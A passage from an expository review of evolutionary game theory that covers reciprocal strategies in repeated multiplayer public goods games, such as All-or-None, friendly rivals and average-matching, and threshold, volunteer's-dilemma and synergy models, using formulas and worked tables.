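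Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, found the same threshold by a different method. They modelled a population whose members all use the same zero-determinant strategy, which shifts in small steps towards nearby variants that earn more. The slope s does not change, but the baseline rises to full cooperation if s is above 1 − 1/(n − 1) and falls to mutual defection if s is below it.

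Their simulations also show that generous players can pass the threshold and still lose to defectors. They kept the return per contribution at 0.75 for every group size, so a smaller return does not explain the worse results in larger groups. Against defectors, generous players with a slope of about 0.91 became the more common type once the population had at least 3 members for pairs, 5 for groups of three and 12 for groups of five. In groups of ten, defectors eliminated them at every population size from 10 to 1,000, although 0.91 exceeds the required 0.89. Passing the threshold protects generous players only while nearly everybody is generous. According to Chen and colleagues, increasing the size of mixed groups raises the defectors' gains from exploitation by more than it raises the benefits that generous players bring each other. By contrast, extortion succeeds in pairs only in very small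 populations, but in groups of ten selection favoured it at every population size they tried.

### Longer memories

Players who remember more than one round could respond to a pattern of behaviour instead of a single move. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) studied strategies that depend on how often the player and the others cooperated over the last m rounds, for any m. They called a cooperative strategy robust if, once everybody uses it, selection favours no mutant that would end full cooperation. They calculated the share of cooperative strategies that are robust, and did the same for strategies that sustain universal defection.

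The share of robust cooperative strategies falls as groups grow, while the share of robust defecting strategies rises. Simulations to check this calculation exposed a million randomly drawn strategies of each kind to 100,000 random mutants with the same memory, and the simulated shares followed the calculated ones.

Larger populations have the opposite effect to larger groups. In a finite population a deviant competes partly with the very people it harms, so it can gain ground by hurting its companions more than itself. The algebra for generous strategies makes the size of this effect visible. A given resident shares a group with the single deviant with probability (n − 1)/(Z − 1), and the condition for the deviant to have no advantage becomes

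s ≥ 1 − 1/(n − 1) + 1/(Z − 1).

For groups of five, this requires a slope of about 0.76 in a population of 100 and 0.86 in a population of 10. If the whole population plays in a single group, n equals Z and only a slope of s = 1 remains. Stewart and Plotkin reach the same conclusion for a much wider class of strategies. When n = Z, only rules resembling tit-for-tat are robust, and mistakes destroy their cooperation. But robust cooperative strategies exist for any group size if the population is sufficiently larger than the group.

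A longer memory raises the share of cooperative strategies that are robust and lowers the share of defecting strategies that are. It gives players more ways to punish a rare defector, but it helps defectors much less in punishing a rare cooperator, because they are already defecting. The effect is smaller in large groups, where punishment has less weight in the robustness condition. Stewart and Plotkin calculated the effect of memory for pairs, so their numbers do not measure how far a long memory could offset the effect of a large group.

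Neither cooperation nor defection is permanent, even when the strategies that sustain it are robust. Chance can replace a robust cooperative strategy with a fragile one that looks identical until somebody defects, just as unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of tit-for-tat players. A defecting mutant can then take over. Universal defection similarly breaks down when robust defectors drift towards strategies that a cooperative mutant can exploit. The population alternates between cooperative and defecting periods. Cooperative periods last longer when a larger share of cooperative strategies is robust, and the same is true of defection. Larger groups shorten the cooperative periods because a population that drifts among cooperative strategies reaches a fragile one sooner.

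Stewart and Plotkin also let memory length evolve, in a population of ten players with r = 1.2 and c = 1 who all began by remembering one round. When players interacted in pairs, defecting strategies dominated at first. Memory then lengthened, cooperative strategies replaced the defecting ones, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. Longer memory gave no advantage against robust strategies, which resist opponents of any memory length, but it spread because players who had it were better at invading fragile populations. When all ten players shared one game, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection stayed dominant.

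This contrast overstates the effect of group size alone. Because r stayed at 1.2, the return per contribution dropped from 0.6 in pairs to 0.12 in the group of ten. The group of ten was also the whole population, which is the least favourable case for cooperation in the theory. A group of ten within a population of a thousand would have been a fairer test.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* raises the further reservation that Stewart and Plotkin do not explicitly describe which long-memory strategies are in equilibrium. Their results show how large the set of good strategies is, but give a player little help in finding one.

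### Limits of the models

All these models assume an infinitely repeated game. In a game of T rounds, a zero-determinant player can still enforce the relation, but with an error of at most c/T per round in the versions above, where c is the cost of cooperating. This error hardly matters over a hundred rounds, but over five it can reach a fifth of c, enough to cover a defector's gain in many groups.

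The simulations with all memory-one strategies also depend on how new strategies arise. Hilbe and colleagues drew each probability uniformly between 0 and 1, as did Chen and colleagues. Uniform draws rarely produce the rules that matter most, which have probabilities near 0 or 1, and they worked badly for Nowak even in pairs. The problem gets worse as the group grows. In a pair, a random draw has one chance in 10,000 of coming within 0.1 of all four probabilities of win-stay lose-shift. In a group of five, its chance of coming that close to all ten probabilities of All-or-None is one in ten billion. Some of the decline in cooperation that Hilbe and colleagues observed may therefore come from the difficulty of finding good strategies by chance, not from weakness in the strategies.

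Finally, exact simulations have covered only small groups. The usual method tracks every combination of the players' moves, which gives 32 combinations for five players, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Hilbe and colleagues put the practical limit at between five and ten players. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by counting the cooperators of each type instead of tracking individuals. With two strategies in a group of ten, they need at most 60 combinations, so they could include groups of that size. The condition on the slope needs no simulation and holds for groups of any size, but it applies only to players whose probability of cooperating changes by an equal step with each additional cooperator. Such players respond only slightly to one defector in a large group.

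## Reciprocal rules that still work in larger groups

Defenders of reciprocity have answered the pessimistic results by arguing that the early models tested the wrong rules. Reciprocators do not have to raise or lower their cooperation in equal steps. In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) point out that threshold reciprocators follow only a small subset of the rules available to a group member.

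Even threshold rules leave some room for cooperation. Van Segbroeck, Pacheco and colleagues studied players who reciprocate towards the group as a whole in *Emergence of fairness in repeated group interactions* (2012). Their populations had both critical masses and stable mixtures, and cycled between cooperation and defection. The number of contributors players came to demand depended on the payoffs. But a threshold reciprocator never contributes after a round in which everybody defected, so a group of them that stops contributing cannot start again.

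### All-or-None

An All-or-None player contributes if all n group members contributed in the last round or if all of them defected, and otherwise defects. In a group of two, this strategy is win-stay lose-shift.

Five such players with r = 3 and c = 1 each earn 2 per round when everyone contributes. If one of them defects by accident, the round is mixed, so all five defect in the next round. That round is unanimous, so all five contribute again in the one after. The group loses one round of cooperation, and nobody needs to know who made the mistake.

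If one of the five is instead a permanent defector, the first round is mixed, so the four All-or-None players defect in the second. Everyone has now defected, so the four contribute again, and the group alternates for the rest of the game. The defector earns 2.4 and 0 in turn, or 1.2 on average, while the other four average 0.7. The defector does better than the rest of its group but worse than players in groups without a defector, who earn 2 in every round. In a large, well-mixed population, nearly all of the defector's competitors are in those other groups, so defection becomes less common.

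In a group of any size, the defector collects rc(n − 1)/n every second round, and players in fully cooperative groups earn rc − c every round. Without errors and with unlimited repetition, the defector gains nothing if

r − 1 ≥ r(n − 1)/(2n), which simplifies to r ≥ 2n/(n + 1).

The required r is 1.33 in pairs, 1.67 in groups of five and 1.82 in groups of ten, and it never exceeds 2.

The required r never rises above 2, however large the group. The earlier results would suggest that it grows without limit, since the critical mass of strict reciprocators climbs towards 100% and generous players have to give up nearly all their generosity. But a player who defects once saves only c(1 − r/n), which is never more than c. The whole group then defects for a round, which costs the player c(r − 1), and this loss does not shrink as members are added. Measured by the return per contribution, r/n, the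 requirement falls from 0.67 in pairs to 0.18 in groups of ten and 0.02 in groups of a hundred.

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, reached the rule from the other direction. They asked what a good strategy for any group should do, and listed three properties: it keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation, it gets a group of like-minded players back to cooperation within k rounds of a mistake, and it punishes a defection for at least k rounds. Every strategy with all three is equivalent to a version of All-or-None that contributes only if each of the last k rounds was unanimous. When this version meets its payoff condition, no deviation pays, however complicated the deviant's strategy or long its memory. For the linear public goods game the condition becomes

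r ≥ (k + 1)n/(kn + 1),

which in very large groups approaches 1 + 1/k. Players who insist on two unanimous rounds therefore need an r of at most 1.5, and those who insist on three need at most 1.33. The longer punishment deters defectors at a lower return, but the group also pays for it after every honest mistake.

To see whether other cooperative equilibria exist, Hilbe and colleagues checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies with a two-round memory in the two-player game. Eleven were fully cooperative and stable, and each behaved like one of the All-or-None rules or a delayed copy of one. In simulations of 100 players who met in pairs, cooperation rose sharply once b exceeded 1.5c with a two-round memory, or about 2c with a one-round memory. The corresponding result for groups is based on the payoff condition and on simulations of the public goods game with a one-round memory.

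All-or-None also resists the slow drift towards unconditional cooperation that undermines tit-for-tat. Suppose an unconditional cooperator joins four All-or-None players. After the first mistake the four defect, but the newcomer keeps contributing, so no round is unanimous and the four continue to defect. With 5% errors this lasts about 25 rounds, until the newcomer defects by mistake and the group is briefly unanimous. Everyone earns less than under full cooperation, and the newcomer earns least. The protection against drift is incomplete in an endless game, because a strategy that departs from All-or-None for only a finite number of rounds has the same long-run payoff and can spread by chance. Discounting future rounds removes this problem if players care enough about the future.

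### Which rule evolution settles on

Pinheiro and colleagues let players use any deterministic rule, including All-or-None, that specifies a first move and a response to each possible number of contributors in the last round. There are 2^(n+2) such rules for a group of n players, or 16 for pairs, 128 for groups of five and 4,096 for groups of ten. Populations of 100 formed random groups of 2 to 10 players, games lasted 25 rounds on average (w = 0.96), and players did the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time. Mutations were rare, and players imitated others with a probability that rose with the difference in payoff.

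At every group size, the population spent at least three quarters of its time with rules that contribute after everyone cooperated, and at least three quarters with rules that contribute after everyone defected. Players usually defected after a mixed round, though evolution firmly fixed fewer of these responses in larger groups. In groups of five, the pattern held for error rates up to about 20%. When errors exceeded 10%, the evolved rules also began to contribute after nearly unanimous rounds.

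Restricting players to deterministic rules made All-or-None much easier to find. In groups of five, two of the 128 rules are All-or-None, one for each possible first move, whereas randomly drawn continuous probabilities are almost never close to it.

The payoffs helped All-or-None at least as much. Pinheiro and colleagues fixed each player's return from a contribution at 0.85 of the amount contributed, so the multiplication factor r rose from 1.7 in pairs to 8.5 in groups of ten. A player who defects once gains 0.15c at either size, but then loses 0.7c during the punishment round in a pair and 7.5c in a group of ten. Their finding that All-or-None does well at every size up to ten therefore applies to groups in which cooperation becomes more productive as members join.

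Even so, All-or-None has to become common before it pays. When Pinheiro and colleagues set it against unconditional defectors in groups of five, selection favoured it only above a critical mass, which was smaller for higher r. For an endless game without errors in a very large population, the critical mass x follows from the payoffs above:

x^(n−1) = (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

The formula for strict reciprocators is the same except that T − 1 multiplies the denominator, so they need a smaller share of the population when the game is longer. A longer game does not help All-or-None players, because they keep contributing every second round when there is a defector in their group. With r = 3, All-or-None players need 67% of the population in groups of five and 89% in groups of ten, while strict reciprocators in a ten-round game need 39% and 70%. At a return per contribution of 0.85, All-or-None players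 need 21% in pairs, 46% in groups of five and 65% in groups of ten.

### What mistakes do to a large group

All-or-None recovers from one mistake in two rounds, but larger groups make mistakes more often. If each of n players errs independently with probability ε, the chance that nobody errs in a round is (1 − ε)^n. At a 5% error rate, this is about 0.60 in groups of ten and 0.08 in groups of fifty.

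Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, calculated how often a group of n All-or-None players cooperates when each player errs with probability ε. The players always intend the same action, so a round is unanimous if nobody errs or everybody does, which has probability q = (1 − ε)^n + ε^n. They therefore intend to contribute in a fraction q of all rounds, and their actual cooperation rate is ε + (1 − 2ε)q. If they require k unanimous rounds before contributing, q^k replaces q. Requiring two rounds in a group of ten therefore reduces cooperation about as much as requiring one in a group of twenty.

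Mistakes also weaken the deterrent. Punishment discourages defection only if it would not have come anyway, and in a large group someone else has probably slipped already. An intended defection lowers the chance that the next round is cooperative by (1 − 2ε)[(1 − ε)^(n−1) − ε^(n−1)], and All-or-None resists deviants only if

(1 − 2ε)[(1 − ε)^(n−1) − ε^(n−1)](r − 1) ≥ 1 − r/n.

For pairs with 1% errors, this requires a benefit of 2.04 times the cost, which matches what Hilbe and colleagues found when they checked all two-round strategies. The results for larger groups with 5% errors are as follows.

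| Group size n | r required without errors | r required with 5% errors | Chance of an error-free round | Cooperation rate if all play All-or-None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 0.77 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.35 | 0.60 | 59% |
| 20 | 1.90 | 3.44 | 0.36 | 37% |
| 50 | 1.96 | 11.5 | 0.08 | 12% |

The required r stays at or below 2 only if the group as a whole rarely makes mistakes. With a 1% error rate, a group of fifty needs an r of about 2.6 and cooperates 60% of the time.

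A group can lose less cooperation to mistakes by tolerating some of them. The adaptive coordination strategy that Zhang and colleagues propose works like All-or-None until the group has been unanimous for a set number of further rounds, t, and then overlooks a single mixed round before it starts counting again. By their formula, with one unanimous round needed to start cooperating, t = 1 and 5% errors, it raises the cooperation rate in a group of ten from 59% to 76%. In a group of fifty the rate barely changes, because unanimous rounds are too rare to build up tolerance. The strategy did well in their evolutionary contests against well-known memory-one strategies, but they calculated its payoffs from two-player games. A player who knew the rule could defect once after every t unanimous rounds and never be punished.

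Two All-or-None players also need the same memory length to cooperate, according to the 2025 paper *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*. Suppose one contributes after one unanimous round and the other only after two. After a mistake, both defect. The first then contributes while the second still defects, and this mixed round makes both defect again. The cycle repeats until another mistake happens to synchronize them.

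Mistakes can help threshold reciprocators. Choi and Huhh (2021), in *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, start from the result that without errors only the strictest threshold rule can resist defectors. Even that rule is vulnerable to drift, because softer reciprocators behave identically until somebody defects. When cooperators sometimes defect by accident, the softer players keep contributing for a round after the strict ones have stopped, which lowers their payoffs. The strictest rule then becomes evolutionarily stable.

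More surprisingly, the softer rules also become evolutionarily stable if the game is likely enough to continue, because errors allow a single player's defection to decide whether cooperation lasts. In a group of five reciprocators who each tolerate one defection among their companions and err 5% of the time when trying to cooperate, cooperation collapses only when two or more err in the same round, which happens about once in 44 rounds. If one member always defects, a single mistake by any of the other four ends cooperation, after about 5 rounds on average. Without errors, this defector would exploit the group for the whole game.

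However, cooperation does not last when players make errors. A group of strict reciprocators cooperates for 1/(1 − w) rounds on average without errors, but for only 1/(1 − w(1 − ε)^n) rounds with them. For w = 0.96 and ε = 0.05, errors shorten cooperation from 25 rounds to about 3.9 in groups of five and 2.4 in groups of ten. Choi and Huhh show that cooperative rules can be stable despite errors, but stable rules of this kind produce little cooperation in a large group.

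### Friendly rivals

A permanent defector in a group of All-or-None players earns c/2 more per round than each of the others. This matters little in a large population, where most All-or-None players never meet the defector, but it matters in a small one. With r = 3 and groups of five, a lone defector earns more than the average All-or-None player in a population of seven, but less in a population of eight.

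Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek looked for a strategy without this weakness in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*. A friendly rival achieves full cooperation with its own kind when errors are rare, and never lets any co-player earn more than it does in the long run. These two properties make cooperation an equilibrium. If one member of a group of friendly rivals deviates, it earns no more than the others, and so no more than the group average, which cannot exceed the payoff of full cooperation. The argument holds for every group size and every r between 1 and n.

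Murase and Baek's strategy has five rules. In simplified form, a player should:

1. Cooperate if everyone cooperated in the last round.
2. Accept punishment. If full cooperation broke down recently and the player has since defected at least as often as every other member, cooperate.
3. Punish. If another member has defected more often since the breakdown, defect.
4. Recover. If nobody remembers a round of full cooperation, but all players except one cooperated in the last round, cooperate.
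5. Defect in every other case.

The first three rules also require that no two members' defection counts differ by n or more over the remembered rounds. If one of three players defects by mistake, that player cooperates in the next round while the other two defect. All three have then defected once and earned the same, and cooperation resumes. The player who made the mistake loses the gain from it, whereas under All-or-None that player keeps it.

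Players need to remember 2n − 1 rounds for this to work. In the worst case, n − 1 mistakes occur, one every second round, each just as the group is about to recover, and players must still remember the last round of full cooperation. Correcting that many mistakes matters because a group stuck in full defection escapes only when n − 1 members cooperate by accident in the same round. A group that can correct n − 1 mistakes therefore leaves defection far more often than it leaves cooperation as errors become rarer.

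A complete table of instructions must cover 2^(n(2n−1)) possible histories, which is 64 for pairs, 32,768 for groups of three and about 268 million for groups of four. Murase and Baek point out that players need little of this detail, because the rules mostly depend on the last round and on differences in how often each member has defected. Slow recovery is a greater difficulty. The chance of escaping from full defection is nε^(n−1) per round, where ε is the error rate. With 1% errors, a group of three takes about 3,300 rounds on average to recover, and a group of five about 20 million. Murase and Baek also expect that a fixed error rate may limit the group size at which the strategy still favours cooperation.

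They tested its evolution only in groups of two and three. They added the strategy to the full set of deterministic memory-one rules, 16 for pairs and 64 for groups of three, and varied the population size and the benefit of cooperation. A cooperator gave the same total benefit in either group size, split equally among its co-players. In groups of three, the new strategy became by far the most common at moderate population sizes and benefits. It also did well in pairs, but win-stay lose-shift partly replaced it when the population or the benefit was large, because a third rule could spread by drift and make it easier for win-stay lose-shift to take over.

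Murase and Baek then exposed a population of ten friendly rivals, playing in groups of three, to five million random mutants with the same memory length. None had a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant. They can prove that this holds for every mutant when the game is played in pairs, but the proof fails for groups of three or more, because a mutant might cooperate with the residents while they are the majority in a group and stop cooperating with them once mutants are the majority.

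### Matching the average

Reciprocity can also work in larger groups if players can contribute any amount. In *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, Masanori Takezawa and Michael Price compared all-or-nothing reciprocity with continuous reciprocity, in which players adjust how much they give to how much the others gave. Continuous reciprocators needed a much smaller starting share of the population to win against defectors than all-or-nothing reciprocators did. The difference was larger when players tended to be grouped with others of the same type.

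In the simplest version, players contribute fully in the first round and then match the average of the other members' last contributions. If j of a player's n − 1 companions are matchers and the rest defect, the matchers' contributions are multiplied by j/(n − 1) each round. With one defector among nine companions, contributions fall by a ninth per round, whereas strict reciprocators stop contributing as soon as one member defects. Matchers therefore continue to benefit from each other in groups that include defectors.

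With a return per contribution (r/n) of 0.6 and w = 0.9, the critical mass of matchers is about 33% of the population in groups of five, 40% in groups of ten and 44% in groups of a hundred. For strict reciprocators it is 39%, 59% and 93%. As groups grow very large, the critical mass of matchers approaches (1 − r/n)/w, which stays well below 100% as long as r/n does not fall. This agrees with Takezawa's claim in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, a talk on the model, that reciprocal cooperation becomes more likely to evolve even in randomly formed groups of more than a hundred.

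By the same formula, the critical mass is close to zero only if the return per contribution is close to its upper bound of 1. Takezawa and Price found that matchers could realistically invade defectors only in this narrow range. If r stays fixed, the return per contribution falls as members join, and gradual withdrawal becomes too weak a punishment. With r = 3 and w = 0.9, a lone defector outperforms matchers in any group of more than 21.

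### Reciprocators who live alongside others

Reciprocators may sustain cooperation without taking over a population. In experiments, conditional cooperators often appear together with people who nearly always defect and a few who nearly always cooperate. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, asked whether selection could maintain such a mixture. Their conditional cooperators are "moody", meaning that after cooperating they are more likely to cooperate again when more of the others cooperated, and after defecting they cooperate with a fixed, low probability.

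For pairs, they found stable mixtures over a wide range of behaviour. One consisted of 50% conditional cooperators, 39% defectors and 11% cooperators. Populations that started too far from the mixture ended up all defectors. In groups of three the mixture was less robust. In groups of four it existed only in an extremely narrow range, where changing one probability by about 1% shifted it noticeably, and most starting points led to universal defection. They found no mixture in groups of five, and they proved that none exists as groups become infinitely large, because one player's behaviour then has no effect on how the conditional cooperators respond.

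Each player in this model plays a separate two-player game with every other member, so the cost and benefits of cooperating both grow with group size and the payoff per co-player stays the same. Grujić and colleagues note that, for some parameter values, moody conditional cooperators can still take over an infinitely large group, even one made up of defectors. But according to their equations, this happens only if the conditional cooperators cooperate less often than the defectors, who cooperate occasionally in the model, so the takeover does not help cooperation.

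Mixtures last longer in a model with a different kind of conditional player. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) studied a hump-shaped pattern of giving found in about 10% of participants in experiments. These players match the average contribution of the others until it reaches about half, and then give less as the others give more.

Otsubo and colleagues simulated 250 groups of 3 to 16 players, starting with defectors only. Players could cooperate unconditionally, defect unconditionally, match the average or follow the hump-shaped rule. The return per contribution stayed at 0.4, so r grew with group size from 1.2 to 6.4. They also varied how the group's output depended on contributions, from a nearly straight line to a sudden step at half the maximum.

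With a fairly steep curve, matchers made up 96% of the population in groups of four. In groups of twelve, 56% of players followed the hump-shaped rule, 23% cooperated unconditionally, and the cooperation rate was 56%. In groups of sixteen, defectors were the most common type and cooperation fell to about 5%. Without the hump-shaped rule, defectors prevailed in groups of nine or more, so adding this partly exploitative rule extended cooperation to larger groups.

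The mixture works because hump-shaped players need an unconditional cooperator in their group to pass the step. On their own, they contribute at most half of the maximum, which is not enough, but one unconditional cooperator always lifts the group above the step. In a group of twelve, for example, the other eleven settle at contributions of about 48%, and the average reaches 52%. The cooperator gives up at most one full contribution and, if the step is sharp, gains a return of 4.8. When unconditional cooperators become common, most groups pass the step without an additional one, and hump-shaped players earn more by giving less. Selection therefore returns the population to the mixture. In the representative case that Otsubo and colleagues analysed, neither defectors nor matchers could invade the mixture.

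The coexistence depends on whether the players' behaviour fits the payoffs. If hump-shaped players start to cut their contributions before the group reaches the step, the rule no longer benefits those who follow it and can undermine cooperation. Otsubo and colleagues leave open whether real people adjust their turning point to the situation.

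## Thresholds and diminishing returns: when cooperators and defectors coexist

Cooperation in the linear public goods game needs reciprocity because contributing costs a player c(1 − r/n) in every round, whatever the others do. In many other group tasks, a contributor's gain depends on how many others contribute, and for some numbers it exceeds the cost, so cooperation can last even among strangers who meet only once. One sentinel can be enough to protect a whole group of animals, so a second adds little. Bark beetles gain nothing from attacking a tree until there are enough of them to overcome its defences. *Group size effects in social evolution* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2018) gives both examples.

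In their 2012 review of one-shot public goods games, the biologists Marco Archetti and István Scheuring write that "no linear public goods have been reported" outside behavioural experiments. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) quote this remark in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* and add that theorists and experimenters have nevertheless concentrated on the linear game.

### The gain function

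The difference a_j − b_j is what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when j of the other n − 1 group members cooperate. In a large, well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, the average of these gains is the gain function:

g(x) = Σ C(n−1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(n−1−j) (a_j − b_j), summed over j from 0 to n − 1.

C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n − 1 companions, so the factor in front of each gain is the probability of having exactly j cooperating companions. Replicator dynamics becomes

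dx/dt = x(1 − x) g(x).

Cooperators spread where g(x) is positive and decline where it is negative. A mixed equilibrium is a share at which g(x) is zero.

In a two-player game, g(x) = (1 − x)(a_0 − b_0) + x(a_1 − b_1) is a straight line, which can cross zero only once, so there is at most one mixed equilibrium. With three players g(x) is a quadratic, which can cross zero twice, and with n players it can cross up to n − 1 times.

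The signs of the gains largely determine what happens. When cooperators are rare, almost no player has cooperating companions, so g(x) is close to a_0 − b_0. When nearly everyone cooperates, it is close to a_{n−1} − b_{n−1}. As x rises, the weight shifts gradually from the first gain in the list to the last. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, show that the number of mixed equilibria equals the number of times the gains change sign along this list, or is smaller by an even number. An equilibrium at which g(x) touches zero without crossing it counts twice. One sign change therefore guarantees exactly one mixed equilibrium, and two sign changes allow two or none.

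For a game to have n − 1 equilibria, the gains would have to change sign with every additional cooperator, which is hard to imagine in a real task. Most games in the literature have at most two sign changes.

| Value of each further contribution | Sign of the gain as more companions cooperate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, and below its cost | always negative | Defectors take over |
| Falling | positive, then negative | A stable mixture, from any mixed start |
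| Rising | negative, then positive | Above a critical mass everyone cooperates; below it nobody does |
| Rising, then falling | negative, positive, negative | A critical mass with a stable mixture above it, or, if cooperation costs too much, defectors take over |

In all four cases, defectors still earn more than cooperators within every mixed group. But cooperators can earn more on average across the population, because their own contributions make their groups more productive. Suppose a group of five needs three contributors to secure a benefit of 5 for each member, and contributing costs 1. When half the population cooperates, a cooperator has at least two cooperators among the other four members 69% of the time and earns 2.44 on average. A defector needs at least three, which happens 31% of the time, and earns 1.56 on average.

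### When one volunteer is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor secures the benefit b for everyone, a player gains b − c by volunteering if nobody else does, and otherwise loses c. All of a player's companions defect with probability (1 − x)^(n−1), so

g(x) = b(1 − x)^(n−1) − c,

and the population settles at

x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

For a cost of one fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

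| Group size n | Share of volunteers | Average number of volunteers in a group | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 20% |

A player does equally well by volunteering or defecting when the chance that all the others defect equals c/b. Selection holds that chance at c/b, here 20%, for every group size, so members of larger groups volunteer less often. The chance that nobody volunteers is smaller, because the player might volunteer too, but the difference shrinks toward zero as groups grow.

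Although larger groups fail more often, the average payoff at equilibrium is the same for every group size. A defector receives b unless all its companions defect, which happens with probability c/b, so it earns b(1 − c/b) = b − c. Volunteers earn the same amount, which is also what everyone would earn if everyone volunteered. With b = 5 and c = 1, this payoff is 4. A group whose members took turns volunteering would earn b − c/n per member, which is 4.5 in pairs and 4.9 in groups of ten. Larger groups therefore fall further short of what they could achieve by coordinating.

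The snowdrift game is closely related to the volunteer's dilemma. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift both get home if either of them clears the road, and if both shovel they split the work. In the n-player version, one or more cooperators secure the benefit for everyone and share the cost equally. With c/b = 0.2, the stable share of cooperators is 89% in pairs and 25% in groups of ten, compared with 80% and 16% in the volunteer's dilemma. Because cooperators sometimes share the cost, the average payoff rises with group size, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, from 4.44 in pairs to 4.62 in groups of ten (with b = 5 and c = 1).

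### When the task needs several contributors

Suppose instead that every member receives b if at least m members contribute, and that contributors pay c whether or not the group succeeds. A player then gains from contributing only when pivotal, which means that exactly m − 1 companions contribute. The gain function is b times the chance of being pivotal, minus the cost:

g(x) = b C(n−1, m−1) x^(m−1) (1 − x)^(n−m) − c.

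For m between 2 and n − 1, the chance of being pivotal is zero when nobody cooperates, rises to a peak at x = (m − 1)/(n − 1), and falls back to zero when everyone cooperates. If the peak is above c/b, there is a critical mass of cooperators to the left of the peak and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors to the right. If the peak is below c/b, defectors take over from any starting mixture.

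In a group of five that needs three contributors, a player is pivotal with probability 6x²(1 − x)², where x is the fraction of cooperators in the population. This probability peaks at 0.375, so cooperation can persist if contributing costs 0.2 of the benefit. Setting the probability equal to 0.2 gives a critical mass of about 24% cooperators and a stable mixture with about 76%, at which groups succeed 91% of the time.

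In a group of 25 that needs 13 contributors, again a bare majority at the same cost per contributor, a player's chance of being pivotal never exceeds 0.161. The expected benefit of contributing is therefore always less than its cost, and cooperation dies out. Joshi's softer reciprocators faced the same obstacle in larger groups. At this cost, a majority task can sustain cooperation in groups of up to 16.

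Cooperation is fragile near this limit. In a group of 15 that needs eight contributors, the critical mass is 46% cooperators and the stable mixture has only 54%. If an accident lowers the cooperators' share by slightly more than eight percentage points, selection eliminates the rest, and restoring the original conditions doesn't bring them back. A brief rise in the cost of contributing can have the same irreversible effect (De Jaegher, 2020, *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*).

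### Harder tasks can sustain more cooperation

De Jaegher shows that when the cost of contributing is high, a task that needs more contributors is often no less likely to get them. The peak chance of being pivotal is high when the group needs very few or nearly all of its members to contribute, and lowest when it needs about half. For a group of seven, when the cost is 35% of the benefit, the outcomes are as follows.

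| Contributors needed out of seven | Critical mass | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 26% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | – | 0% |
| 6 | 74% | 90% |
| 7 | 84% | 100% |

At the stable mixtures of cooperators and defectors, groups that need six contributors succeed 86% of the time, while groups that need two succeed only 57%. When a group needs nearly everyone to cooperate and nearly everyone does, a single player's defection is likely to make the group fail.

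De Jaegher connects this to the common-enemy hypothesis, which goes back at least to Peter Kropotkin and holds that harsh conditions encourage cooperation. An example would be prey so large that only a full pack can bring it down. But the table also shows that when the threshold is high, selection favours cooperators only once they make up three quarters of the population. A harsh environment can therefore protect existing cooperation, but it makes cooperation harder to establish.

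The effect is strongest in small groups. If all thresholds are equally likely, and so are all costs between zero and the benefit, defectors inevitably take over in 17% of cases in groups of three, 28% in groups of four and 46% in groups of seven. De Jaegher also cites simulations of structured populations, in which players interact only with neighbours. The pattern was the opposite in these simulations, with intermediate thresholds producing the most cooperation.

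When a group succeeds only if every member cooperates, the game is a stag hunt, named after a hunt that fails if any hunter leaves to chase a hare. Cooperation then spreads only if cooperators make up more than (c/b)^(1/(n−1)) of the population. For c/b = 0.2, this threshold is 20% in pairs, 67% in groups of five and 84% in groups of ten.

The name also covers a game in which a group produces nothing below a threshold and earns the payoffs of the linear public goods game above it. Take groups of five with r = 4 and c = 1. In the linear game defectors take over, because each contribution returns only 0.8 to the contributor. If contributions instead produce nothing until there are three, cooperators spread once they exceed 41% of the population and settle at 82%. Making the first two contributions useless on their own helps cooperation, because the third contributor now activates all three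 and receives 2.4. When r is 3, the third contributor receives only 1.8, which does not make up for the losses in groups where a contribution isn't the third, and defectors take over again.

### From snowdrift to stag hunt in one model

In 2006 Christoph Hauert and colleagues proposed a model of synergy and discounting that joins these games. The first contribution in a group returns rc/n to each member, the second returns v times as much, the third v² times as much, and so on. If v is 1, this is the linear public goods game. If v is less than 1, returns diminish, which the model calls discounting. If v is more than 1, each contribution adds to the effect of the earlier ones, which is synergy. (Hauert and colleagues call this factor w, which in other models is the continuation probability.)

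A player with j cooperating companions gains (rc/n)v^j − c by contributing, and averaging over all groups gives

g(x) = (rc/n)(1 − x + vx)^(n−1) − c.

A mixed equilibrium, if there is one, lies at

x* = [1 − (n/r)^(1/(n−1))] / (1 − v).

With synergy, cooperators spread only if they start above a critical share of the population. In groups of five with r = 3 and v = 1.3, that share is 45%, whereas without synergy cooperators would lose from any starting mix. With discounting, cooperators and defectors can coexist in a stable mixture, but only if r is greater than n, so that a lone contributor gets back more than it contributed. In groups of five with r = 10 and v = 0.6, the mixture has 40% cooperators.

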